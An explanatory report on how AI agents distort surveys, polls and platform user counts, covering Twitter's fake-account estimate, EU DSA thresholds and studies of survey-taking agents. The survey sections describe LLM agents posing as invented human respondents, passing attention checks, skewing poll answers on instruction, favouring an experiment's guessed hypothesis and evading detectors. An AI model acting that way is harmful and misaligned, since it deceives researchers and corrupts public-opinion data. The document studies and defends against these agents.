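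*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the survey case, in which sixteen models estimated what percentage of a population would choose each answer to 961 survey questions. The best model was as accurate, on average, as a random sample of 23 people, and an optimal combination of all sixteen was as accurate as a sample of 25. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the combination would have been as accurate as a sample of 207. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

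These models were used to predict what people would answer. An agent that fills in questionnaires for money doesn't need to match people's answers, so its own could be further off. The Pew Research Center found that even synthetic respondents meant to resemble people exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal (Smith 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). In one test in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a model's answers typically had about half the spread of people's, and for 28 outcomes it gave the same answer every time. If nearly all agents choose an answer that half of people choose, A − H is close to 50 points, and each percentage point of contamination adds about half a point of bias.

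### When contamination does little harm

If agents give the same average answer as people, A − H is zero and even heavy contamination leaves the overall figure unchanged. But confirming this requires a sample of people with no agents in it, and it may not hold for every question.

Contamination can also offset another error by luck. Before any screening, Pew's 2024 sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%, close to the actual result, in which Trump won by about two points. Removing the suspected bogus respondents put Harris ahead by three to seven points, depending on the screen. According to Mercer, this happened because the genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, while the bogus ones tended to say they had voted for the winner.

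Comparisons are often safer than single figures, because a bias that affects both sides equally cancels. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models simulate answers to 60 questions in 12 countries. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country, so subtracting one country's figure from another's removed it. But the average error only fell from 19.9 points for single countries to 16.6 points for differences between them.

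*Big data, big problems* (2021), the Facebook survey designers' reply to Bradley and colleagues, argues that a single measure of bias does not show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. If agents are a constant 5% of respondents and say yes 90% of the time, a real rise in support from 40% to 43% appears as a rise from 42.5% to 45.35%, which is nearly the right size. But if real support stays at 40% while the agents' share doubles to 10%, measured support still rises from 42.5% to 45%.

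## Do the user counts of AI services separate people from agents?

Most of the usage figures that AI companies publish count accounts, messages or payments without separating people from agents. Twitter had a similar problem in 2022, before AI agents could do much with a website. It had told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its daily users, and Elon Musk disputed that figure while trying to get out of his $44 billion agreement to buy the company.

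### Twitter's 5% estimate

Twitter's main measure was "monetizable daily active users", meaning accounts that logged in or otherwise authenticated themselves on a given day. To estimate how many were false, reviewers examined about 100 randomly chosen accounts from each day, or about 9,000 a quarter. According to Twitter's reply to Musk's claims in court, reproduced in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022), Musk objected that 100 accounts were less than 0.00005% of daily users. Twitter called this objection an elementary statistical error.

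Twitter was right, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many accounts are in it and hardly at all on how many are outside it. If 5% of accounts are false, a sample of 9,000 has this standard error:

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 9,000) = 0.0023, or 0.23 percentage points

Because Twitter pooled the daily samples, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.45 points, compared with ±4.3 points for a single day's 100 accounts. If 10% of accounts had been false and the reviewers had recognised them all, a quarterly sample would almost never have come out below 5%.

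The estimate was much more vulnerable to false accounts that the reviewers failed to recognise. Suppose they flag 405 of the 9,000 accounts, or 4.5%, and every flagged account is false. If they recognise only half of all false accounts, the true share is 9%. Reviewing more accounts would not have corrected this error.

Several Twitter reviewers judged each account separately, with access to private data such as contact details and how and when the user had registered, according to Fox Business' *Twitter questioned by SEC on spam, fake account methodology* (2022). Separate reviews catch one reviewer's mistakes, but an account with a convincing history can fool all of them. Twitter told investors that it had "applied significant judgment" and that the real number of fake and spam accounts could be higher.

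Reviewers counted an account as false or spam if it broke Twitter's rules on spam and platform manipulation. An automated account that followed those rules was not counted, so even a perfect review would not have measured how many accounts were automated.

Musk's experts ran a public machine-learning tool on a different set of accounts, the "visible" ones, and found that a third of them may have been false or spam in early July 2022. Musk therefore argued that false accounts made up at least 10% of Twitter's daily users. The share is lower among all daily users if many of them only read and so aren't visible. For example, if 30% of daily users are visible and a third of those are false, then 10% of all daily users are false even if every silent account is genuine.

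Twitter replied that Musk's sample included accounts outside its daily count and left out many inside it. It also pointed out that the tool had labelled Musk's own account a likely bot. One mistake about a famous and unusual account isn't enough to estimate the tool's error rate, but the estimated share of false accounts depends heavily on that rate. If the tool flagged one third of the visible accounts, caught 80% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 25% of the genuine ones, the correction for imperfect detectors would put the false share at about 15%. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the genuine ones, the false share would be under 7%.

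Twitter said it typically removed more than a million spam accounts a day, during or soon after their creation, and locked millions more each week that failed tests meant to tell people from programs. The 5% figure covered only the accounts left after this filtering, so, like DoubleVerify's fraud rate for protected ads, it missed anything that fooled both checks.

### What the SEC asked

On June 15, 2022, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked Twitter to disclose, if material, how it had calculated the 5% and what judgements the estimate relied on. They also asked how Twitter had concluded that its internal controls worked, given that a separate error had inflated its daily user count for three years, from the start of 2019 to the end of 2021.

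Twitter's lawyers described the human reviews and said that the second error came to less than 1% of daily users in each of the last five quarters affected. Twitter's data scientists had found the error by accident in March 2022, while studying possible features involving secondary accounts. Fox Business reported that the SEC closed its review on July 27 and reminded the company that it was responsible for its own disclosures. The letters concerned Twitter's method, and the reported parts don't suggest that SEC staff examined any accounts.

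A company that counts accounts can overstate the number of people because some people have two. The error over secondary accounts arose this way and had nothing to do with bots or deception.

No court decided how many Twitter accounts were false, because Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before the trial. The merger agreement did not mention false accounts, so he would have had to show that Twitter's filings were misleading in a way that severely damaged the company. Twitter's former security chief, Peiter Zatko, had alleged that its executives had no incentive to detect or report the full number of spam bots. That is plausible because its investors and advertisers both wanted a large audience, although Zatko was himself in a dispute with Twitter.

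### The EU's 45-million-user threshold

In the European Union, a provider can have an incentive to report fewer users. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission can designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, undergo independent audits every year, give approved researchers access to data, and pay a fee for its supervision.

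Providers publish their user numbers at least every six months, as an average over the previous six months. The numbers cover what the law calls "active recipients", a broader group than registered users. Under the European Commission's non-binding 2023 guidance, *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients*, somebody who looks at a product on an online marketplace counts even without logging in or buying anything. For a search engine, only those who submit a query and see the results count.

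Recital 77 of the DSA, part of the law's explanatory text, allows but does not require providers to subtract bots and other automated users if they can do so "without further processing of personal data and tracking". Two services with identical traffic could therefore follow the rules and publish different numbers. If each has 44 million human users and 3 million bots, one can report 47 million and qualify as very large while the other reports 44 million and does not.

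The condition about tracking also limits which bots a provider can subtract. A provider can easily remove a scraper that identifies itself, but an agent working in somebody's own browser is hard to find without studying that browser's behaviour, which is the sort of monitoring that Recital 77 avoids encouraging. The legal scholars ten Thije and van Hoboken worried in *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* that the option to subtract bots would still give providers a reason to track visitors more closely.

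They also pointed out that double counting could cause far larger errors than bots. A service that can't tell that a phone and a laptop belong to the same person may count that person twice. If all its visitors use two devices, it could cross the threshold with about half the required number of people. The Commission wants providers to avoid double counting where possible, but the DSA doesn't give providers the right to track people for that purpose.

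### ChatGPT and Roblox

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. The user counts came from the companies (PPC Land, 2026). In its list of designated services, the Commission states that publishing providers' figures does not prejudge its own assessment of how they calculated them. So it does not vouch for their methods and can question them later.

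How much this matters depends on how far a service is above the 45 million threshold. If a provider reports N million users without subtracting bots, the service would fall to the threshold if 1 − 45 ÷ N of those users were automated. The table applies this formula to the three new services and to WhatsApp, which the Commission designated in January 2026 because of its Channels feature.

| Service | Reported monthly users in the EU | Automated share that would bring it down to 45 million |
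|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 159.1 million | 71.7% |
| Reddit | 57.2 million | 21.3% |
| WhatsApp | 51.7 million | 13.0% |
| Roblox | 46.6 million | 3.4% |

Bots almost certainly made no difference to ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), because its reported user counts were far above the threshold. OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in October 2025 (Agence Europe, *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*). The later figure, for the six months to March 2026, was 159.1 million (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). The definition of a user could have changed these figures more than bots did. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the debate was over whether an AI assistant could count as a search engine at all. The Commission decided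 that ChatGPT was a "hybrid service" that qualified.

Whether bots are included in the count could decide the matter for Roblox, a game platform. If 5% of its reported users were automated, which is the upper limit Twitter gave for false accounts, subtracting them would leave 44.3 million. But the Commission's list doesn't show whether Roblox has already subtracted the bots it knows about. If it has, there may be few left to remove.

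A provider near the DSA's user threshold benefits from counting fewer users, while a website that sells ads benefits from counting more. Roblox has both incentives, since it also sells ads. In principle, this should help deter it from misreporting, because if a company told EU regulators that 4% of its users were bots, advertisers would probably ask about them. But companies often report worldwide daily users to investors, while the DSA requires monthly users in the EU, so a company could filter one figure more strictly than the other without an obvious contradiction.

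The Commission doesn't have to accept a low user count. It can ask a provider how it arrived at its figure and, after hearing the provider's side, use other data to decide on a designation. Its list shows Pornhub as "above 45" million, with a note that the Commission itself determined this. It also determined that the adult site Stripchat had fewer than 45 million users, and ended its designation in May 2025.

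### What happened when Zalando subtracted users

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, tried to reduce its user count by excluding people. It sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it an online platform under the DSA. It had reported more than 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 31 million counted, an estimate based on the other sellers' share of sales.

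On September 3, 2025, the EU's General Court ruled against Zalando. The company could not identify which of its 83 million users had seen outside sellers' products, so the court held that the European Commission could assume they all had. Zalando said it would appeal. The Commission now lists two user figures for the company, 74.5 million for its retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. Zalando remains designated, although the second figure is well below the threshold for designation.

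The case concerned human shoppers, but a similar argument could arise over bots. A provider might estimate from a sample that 10% of its visitors are automated without knowing which ones. The ruling leaves open whether that estimate would be enough to justify subtracting 10% from the total. Recital 77 treats automated users as a separate matter, but Zalando's defeat suggests that a provider would be safer with evidence about particular visitors.

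Neither the guidance nor the judgment resolves how to count people who use a service through an agent. The DSA defines a recipient as a "natural or legal person" who uses the service, so an agent is not a recipient. But if someone sends an agent to look through Reddit and reads its summary, that person has arguably used Reddit. The 2023 guidance calls bots and scrapers "inauthentic users", which is a poor description of an agent working for a real person. If Reddit subtracts the agent, it loses that person from its count, but if it keeps the agent, it has the same trouble as Salon in working out how many people the visits represent.

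### What OpenAI counts as a weekly user

OpenAI's best-known figure is the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, which chief executive Sam Altman put at more than 800 million at the company's developer conference in October 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and academic co-authors, explains that the figure is a count of something slightly different.

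OpenAI counts logged-in visitors by distinct login credentials, so someone with a personal and a work address can appear twice. It counts logged-out visitors by browser cookies, so the same person can appear again after clearing them or switching devices. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledged that the number of accounts is therefore probably somewhat higher than the number of people. Their explanation did not cover accounts that programs operate.

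The count of ChatGPT's weekly users does exclude one large group of agents, those that reach OpenAI's models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Developers who build software on the models usually connect this way, and their requests do not pass through ChatGPT. However, an agent that opens ChatGPT in a browser and types into it looks like any other visitor.

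An agent that uses its owner's account does not inflate a user count if the owner would have used ChatGPT that week anyway, because each account is counted only once, however much it is used. Agents do inflate the count when they have their own accounts or keep an account active after its owner has stopped using it. For example, if 1,000 people set an agent to ask ChatGPT for a news summary every morning and 300 of them later stop reading it, all 1,000 are still counted as weekly users.

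### Why messages and tokens are easier to inflate

Measures of activity don't have this protection. Chatterji and colleagues reported that in July 2025 about 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. A program that sent one message a minute would send 10,080 a week. If one account in a thousand did this, those 700,000 accounts would send about 7 billion messages a week, or 39% of the total. Limits on each account make that much automated use unlikely, but a good user count still doesn't guarantee a good message count.

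This affects what we can learn about people from the study. The study found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total in a year. The researchers analysed about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts and excluded accounts that OpenAI had banned or deactivated, which would have removed some abusive automation. They did not report a separate share for agents that OpenAI had not noticed. In mid-2025 such agents were probably too rare on consumer accounts to explain a change of this size, but researchers repeating the study today could not assume that so easily.

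AI companies also publish the number of tokens they process. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. In October 2025, OpenAI said its API handled more than 6 billion tokens a minute, and Google said it processed over 1.3 quadrillion a month. Neither total separates people's requests from agents' requests.

Agents use many tokens because they reread documents, plan, call tools and correct themselves. In *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Anthropic (2025) estimated that a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. If 95 of 100 users chat and the other five use multi-agent systems as often as the others chat, those five account for 44% of the tokens. A company's token total can therefore grow rapidly without any new users. The total is a reasonable measure of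 computing work, which investors may care about, but a poor measure of how many people have adopted AI.

### How Anthropic measures customers and conversations

Anthropic's figures for investors are based on who pays, so they don't show whether a person or an agent is typing. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, counted 11,900 customers above $100,000, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Users of the company's enterprise product who don't write code spent less than $75 a month on average.

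A fake account that never pays can't become one of the 11,900 large customers, but agents can raise a real customer's spending above the threshold. If a company's 200 employees spend $60,000 and it then sets up agents that use another $50,000 worth of Claude, Anthropic gains a large customer although no additional person has started using its product. An investor can count this as real revenue, but someone who wants to know how many workers use AI would learn very little from it.

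Average spending per user is harder to interpret. If an employee's agent works through that employee's account, it raises the average. If the employer gives the agent its own account and counts it as a user, the agent adds to both total spending and the number of users, so the average could rise or fall.

Anthropic has good reason to encourage such agents. It calls them "Virtual Collaborators", AI systems that work alongside people on complex, multi-step tasks. The cover of the prospectus states, as on any US prospectus, that the SEC has not approved the document or checked its accuracy.

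The Anthropic Economic Index, the company's research on how people work with AI, comes closer to separating people from programs. The September 2025 edition analysed a million conversations from the Claude app and a million records from the API, where most requests come from software, and reported the two groups separately. The user handed over a whole task in 77% of the API records and about half of the app conversations.

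The Index calls this pattern "automation", but the word describes how the user and the model divide the work. A person who types "write this report" and does nothing else is automating in this sense, while a program that exchanges drafts with Claude may not be. So the figures don't mean that programs sent 77% of the API requests and half of the app's messages. The split between app and API better indicates whether a person or a program is asking. It is still imperfect, because people chat through other companies' apps that run on the API, and agents can operate the Claude app.

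That division is also weakening. In September 2026, Anthropic began merging its chat app with Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates other software. Pro and Max subscribers got the combined version first, according to the research firm Sacra. According to the prospectus, which Rijo quotes, users can now go from a simple question to "complex, multi-step tasks in the same conversation". So a single conversation may contain one sentence from a person and an hour of work by an agent.

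Counting human messages may not separate people from agents. Anthropic describes a research tool that can count the human messages in each conversation, but chat systems normally label everything on the user's side as "human" or "user" input. If the tool relies on that label, it will also count messages that an agent sends through a person's account.

The main figures compare as follows:

| Measure | What it counts | Treatment of agents |
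|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | Logins and browser cookies | API excluded, agents in the app unaddressed |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | Messages from consumer accounts | API excluded, unnoticed agents in the app unaddressed |
| OpenAI and Google token totals | Text processed | Combined with people |
| Anthropic's customers above $100,000 | Paying customers | Their use adds to the customer's spending |
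| Anthropic Economic Index | Conversations and API records | Partly separated, by app and API |

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, tried to count its agents and also had trouble. AI agents post there, and people are only supposed to watch. Within days of opening, it was advertising about 1.5 million registered agents.

The security company Wiz found that the site's database was exposed to anyone who knew where to look. According to its report, *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), the records listed only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit how fast someone could register new agents. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said that one of his agents had registered 500,000 accounts. If those accounts were still in the total, one person was responsible for a third of the 1.5 million.

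The site also could not check that an agent was an AI, and a person could post as one with a simple script. The count of agents could therefore include humans, the reverse of the usual contamination, as well as accounts that had done nothing after registering. The 1.5 million that journalists quoted as the size of an AI society was a count of completed registrations.

The number of owners was much more informative, and Moltbook already had it. AI companies may have a similar count for paid accounts, because a payment card or an employer's contract links many agents to one customer. Free accounts and visitors who don't log in have no such link.

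### Registered users in the EU AI Act

EU law on AI models also uses registrations. The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including safety evaluations and reports of serious incidents. A model normally qualifies because its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that include the number of registered users.

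Two of these criteria concern reach. One is whether a model has a high impact on the EU market, which the Commission presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no threshold. The Commission also considers a model's abilities, training data and size, so neither criterion is decisive alone.

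Unlike Recital 77 of the DSA, Annex XIII has no rule on bots. It also doesn't require a business to have used the model recently. Suppose a developer has 9,000 real business users in the EU, and people who want free trial credits use agents to register another 1,200 fake firms. The developer's records would then show 10,200 business users, enough for the presumption. The developer would have a strong reason to find the fakes, and could probably remove many by checking company registration numbers.

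An error in the other direction may be harder to correct. One registered business could build a customer-service agent on the model and use it to talk to 5 million people who haven't registered with the developer, and the business would count as one user. Another could run thousands of agents that trade, write software or send messages with hardly any human users.

Removing bots from the count makes sense for the DSA, because many of the risks it covers come from what people see. A model's systemic risk can also come from what its agents do, so a regulator that discarded agents as false users would lose information it needs. It would learn more from separate figures for registered businesses, the people they reach and the agents they run. Annex XIII lists only registered business users and registered end-users, although the Commission may also consider a model's autonomy and access to tools.

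## Are AI agents answering surveys and public consultations?

AI agents can complete online surveys well enough to pass most of the usual quality checks, but field studies have found few of them on the better-run panels. The main exception is Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks where many researchers once recruited participants. Surveys and consultations that anyone can answer through a public link have fewer defences, and some have received large numbers of suspicious responses.

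### What Westwood's agent could do

The current dispute began in late 2025, when the political scientist Sean Westwood published tests of a survey-taking agent he had built. For each run, he gave OpenAI's language model o4-mini an invented identity with an age, income, home state and political party. He used a general prompt to instruct the model to answer as that person would, and gave it each question along with its earlier answers.

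Westwood gave 300 of these identities 20 attention checks each, questions meant to catch careless respondents. The agent made ten errors in the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon. When asked to do something few people can do, such as quote the Constitution exactly, it almost always declined.

The 99.8% figure covers only the agent's answers. To save time, Westwood ran the trials without the part of his program that operates the web page, although he demonstrated the whole program on Qualtrics, a widely used survey platform. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the survey company Prolific, objected in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that Westwood had not compared the agent with real people. Some of the agent's answers look odd. It named about 75% of US state capitals correctly,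 which Westwood called unrealistically high. Among the identities over 65, 94% owned their homes, while none of those under 30 did.

In *Just Be Human* (2026), another team rebuilt the answering part of the agent and compared it with people. Of 200 invented identities, 84 answered "I don't know" at least once, while none of the human respondents did. A researcher with that comparison could have removed 42% of the agents by excluding anyone who gave that answer. The rule would not have worked for long, because changing the prompt is enough to stop those answers.

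Westwood estimated that the agent could complete a typical survey for about five cents, so nearly all of a $1.50 payment would be profit.

He also calculated how many responses it would take to distort an election poll, using seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Adding 10 to 52 agents would have changed which candidate was ahead. Adding 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. Even 97 agents would make up less than 6% of the enlarged sample. These figures assume that the agents are already in the poll, and Westwood acknowledged that an attacker would first have to create accounts and get the panel to select them.

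A pollster might not notice such an attack. When Westwood told his agents to favour the Republicans, the share choosing the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38% to 97%, but their stated party affiliations hardly changed. Pollsters often adjust a sample to have the right mix of Democrats and Republicans. That adjustment would not remove agents that gave implausible votes but stated a plausible party.

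Agents can also distort an experiment without being told to. Westwood gave his agent a well-known study of whether people are more willing to attack a non-democracy than a democracy. The agent usually guessed the hypothesis. It supported a strike on a non-democracy 57% of the time and on a democracy 23% of the time, a difference of 34 points. In an earlier study with people, the figures were 50% and 41%, a difference of 9 points. If agents made up 5% of the participants, the measured difference would rise from 9 points to about 10. The change is small, but it favours the hypothesis, so a researcher has little reason to question it.

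### Three kinds of AI responding

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argued that the debate had mixed up three situations:

- A person answers a survey and gets a chatbot's help with some of the questions.
- A person gives an agent the link to a survey, and the agent completes it.
- An agent lives inside a panel. It holds an account, receives invitations and takes surveys one after another without any human involvement.

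Westwood demonstrated an agent completing a survey it had been given. To stay in a survey panel, an agent would also need a believable account history, and its operator would have to keep the panel provider from noticing that many accounts behave alike. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, compared the first task to taking money from a piggy bank and the second to taking it from a bank vault, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

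Rothschild and colleagues also complained that Westwood had withheld his code, but this is only partly right. He states in his October 2025 draft that the code for generating and analysing the answers is public, and that he withheld only the scripts that enter the answers into Qualtrics, to prevent misuse. Other researchers can therefore check the 99.8% figure, but they cannot run his complete agent against a panel's defences.

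Outsiders have rarely been able to test panels, so the lack of a successful attack on one does not show that panels are safe. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, notes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' countermeasures against a determined attacker.

An agent also doesn't need a false account if a real panel member lets it use theirs. *Who Answered This Survey?* gives the example of a store manager who starts a survey that pays $2.50 after a long shift, reaches a question that requires a written answer, and has his browser's agent finish it. His identity and account history are genuine, so he would pass a check on either. This is a different problem from a bot farm with hundreds of invented members, and the article suggests that shorter surveys and better pay would do more to address it than stricter fraud detection.

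### The Prolific study

Gordon and several colleagues, including Rothschild, looked for agents in real survey samples. Retraction Watch reported in April 2026 that they had collected about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and another 400 from MTurk. Their detector flagged fewer than 1% of the company responses and around 16% of the MTurk responses. The latest abstract of *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* instead lists 13 groups of respondents from 10 platforms. It gives rates of 11 to 16% for MTurk and at most 1% for every other platform.

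Even the flagged MTurk responses may not have come from AI agents. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like the output of old survey-filling scripts. When the researchers had chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure.

In the test before the study, the detector not only caught all 125 AI-completed surveys but also passed all 124 that people had completed. That doesn't mean it never makes mistakes. Suppose it misses a share p of agents. The chance that it catches all 125 is (1 − p)¹²⁵, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.4%:

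(1 − 0.024)¹²⁵ ≈ 0.05

At the 95% confidence level, the test results are compatible with a detector that misses up to 2.4% of agents. By the same calculation, the detector could wrongly flag up to 2.4% of people.

Errors of that size would not change the main finding. A detector that misses 2.4% of agents still catches nearly all of them. If it also wrongly flagged 2.4% of people, it would have flagged about 115 of the 4,800 responses even if people had written them all, but it flagged fewer than 48.

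The choice of test agents is a bigger weakness. Only five agents produced the 125 surveys, each taking the survey 25 times. Even if those five were a random sample of the kinds of agents in use, catching all five would be compatible with missing up to 45% of kinds. The sample was not random, since four of the agents came from well-known AI companies and Prolific's engineers built the fifth. The test therefore provides very little evidence about an unfamiliar agent whose designer wants to avoid detection.

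Prolific also has a financial interest in the result. It funded the study and employs two of the researchers, and a third used to advise it. The others told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them. Westwood declined an invitation to take part, citing that interest. He also pointed out that outsiders can't verify the findings, because Prolific has not given them access to the detector. Gordon has invited Westwood to run his agent against the detector.

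Prolific sells the detector as part of its service. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, wrote that the company pays customers twice the cost of a response if an AI agent is detected in their study. This gives Prolific a reason to keep out agents that its customers might recognise, but it loses no money on agents that nobody detects. The same is true of ad-verification vendors and undetected bots.

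### An independent test of seven platforms

University researchers with a public set of tests found more suspicious responses than Prolific had. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and on several agents. They kept the five that people rarely failed and agents often did. These included a check on typing patterns and instructions that only a program would read. They then counted a response as suspicious if it failed any of the five:

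| Source of respondents | Responses | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The in-person group's failure rate can be used to correct for false alarms. If every agent fails and 2.4% of people do, as in the in-person group, the estimated share of agents on Prolific falls from 6% to about 3.7%. The difference between Prolific (12 failures among 200 respondents) and the in-person group (five among 211) could also be chance. All the other platforms had significantly more failures than the in-person group.

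The commentary *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) says the same figures confirm that AI bots have significantly penetrated all the major platforms. The data do not support that for Prolific. Even for the other platforms, the figures are better read as rates of suspicious behaviour, because people at home can also look things up or paste in text. The in-person participants could not easily do that with a research assistant nearby.

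MTurk's 41% is too high to be all false alarms, though some of it may come from people or simple scripts. The rate now matters less for new research because MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that would avoid detection. All six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey failed. Agents running on their own with an improved version of Westwood's prompt also failed, though this did not test his complete program. When a person helped OpenAI's Atlas browser, a third of the responses passed. A seventh expert, who knew every test and could practise on the survey, built an agent that the researchers never detected.

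That agent took 22.5 minutes, against about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Its cost would have to fall by 84% for it to break even. Zhang and colleagues therefore thought it unlikely that many such agents were earning money undetected. Tchernichovski and Jacoby were less reassured, because AI costs have been falling quickly. They also noted that fraudsters can learn what to avoid from every published set of tests. Tuzhilin found the same dilemma in Google's click filters, but it is worse for scientists because they are supposed to publish their methods.

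The cost of running an agent would also do little to deter someone who wants to influence a poll rather than earn money. The 97 responses in Westwood's worst case would cost about $600, at $6.23 each. The attacker would still need 97 accounts that the panel trusts, so how well the panel screens new members matters more than that cost.

### People who get help from a chatbot

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed AI assistance directly. They recruited 408 Prolific participants who used ChatGPT at least weekly and were willing to share their chat histories and records of completed studies. They matched the times in the two sets of records to see what participants had asked ChatGPT during a study.

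ChatGPT supplied or contributed to an answer in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%. The rate did not rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Of the 408 people, 21 made 64% of the assisted submissions. More than half of the assisted submissions included help with an opinion or another personal answer, and about half involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not cover.

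These results help explain why estimates of AI use vary so much. Only 1% of submissions involved AI assistance, but 68% of participants had used it at least once. A survey that asks people whether they have ever used AI will therefore get a much higher figure than the share of answers affected. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific participants, 11% said they had used AI to help with a study, and an indirect method meant to protect their anonymity gave 14%. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of participants reported using AI to write answers or choose options.

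The people who shared their records may not be typical. Someone who runs agents for a living is unlikely to give researchers a chat history. Three quarters of the 408 also used other AI services, and the study did not include those records. On the other hand, the sample included only regular ChatGPT users, who probably use AI in surveys more than other participants.

Westwood and Samuel Frederick had published a higher estimate in February 2026, after checking one platform for unusual typing speeds and pasted text. According to Sehgal and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick estimated in their reply that 4.4% of responses were AI-assisted and projected that this would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. Under the contamination formula, 4.4% of responses can shift a result that much only if the assisted answers differ from the rest by about 52 points. That could happen on a particular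 question, but it is close to the most extreme case, and we can learn little from it about a typical question.

Rothschild and colleagues objected that the 4.4% was probably too high for a well-run study, because Westwood and Frederick gave no sign of using established methods to discourage AI use. They added that the reply left out the questionnaire and the sampling procedure, so nobody could tell what its method had measured. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's work, rejected their criticism in May 2026. One of the critics works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

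Copying and pasting is an ambiguous sign of chatbot use. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of participants in one Prolific pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some had clearly used a chatbot, since one answer included the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Others may have pasted the question into a translator or moved their own text around. The 45% is therefore an upper limit on the share who used a chatbot by copying and pasting on that page, and is weak evidence about surveys in general.

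### Suspected bots that turned out to be people

Researchers have mistaken people for bots before. In 2022, two psychologists reported that less than 3% of the responses in an MTurk sample came from humans. Critics replied that the psychologists had counted unfinished questionnaires and treated failed attention checks as proof of a bot, although people often fail such checks.

Litman and his colleagues investigated who was behind MTurk accounts with a record of poor answers. They showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which many Indians call a brinjal, and 96% of these respondents gave the Indian name. The respondents also made typically human errors, such as guessing a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number. Litman's team then held video interviews with the holders of accounts suspected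 of being bots and met real people, many of whom spoke little English and were pretending to be in the United States.

An organised trade was behind them. Litman found online groups that shared advice on getting into surveys and Facebook posts offering MTurk accounts for sale. US prosecutors have also charged eight people with conspiring to bill $10 million for fraudulent market research. So human survey farms can operate on a large scale without AI, much as click farms do in advertising.

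Litman has a commercial interest, because CloudResearch sells screened participants. His team also did this work between 2018 and 2023, before anyone could easily buy an agent that fills in surveys. CloudResearch acknowledges that a click-farm worker with limited English can now use AI to write fluent answers. The person in the video interview might still be real but have a chatbot write many of their survey answers, and a test based on the word "brinjal" would no longer expose them.

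A more recent false alarm concerned reaction times. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suspected that some of their 39 Prolific participants were bots because some response times resembled simulated data. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* argued that unusual reaction times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues agreed that their markers were not enough to show that bots had taken part, but maintained that such studies are vulnerable.

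### Which surveys about AI are exposed?

A survey's exposure to fraud depends mainly on whether people can volunteer for it. On an opt-in panel, a fraudster can sign up several times and take surveys all day. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as a list of home addresses, and only those people can take part.

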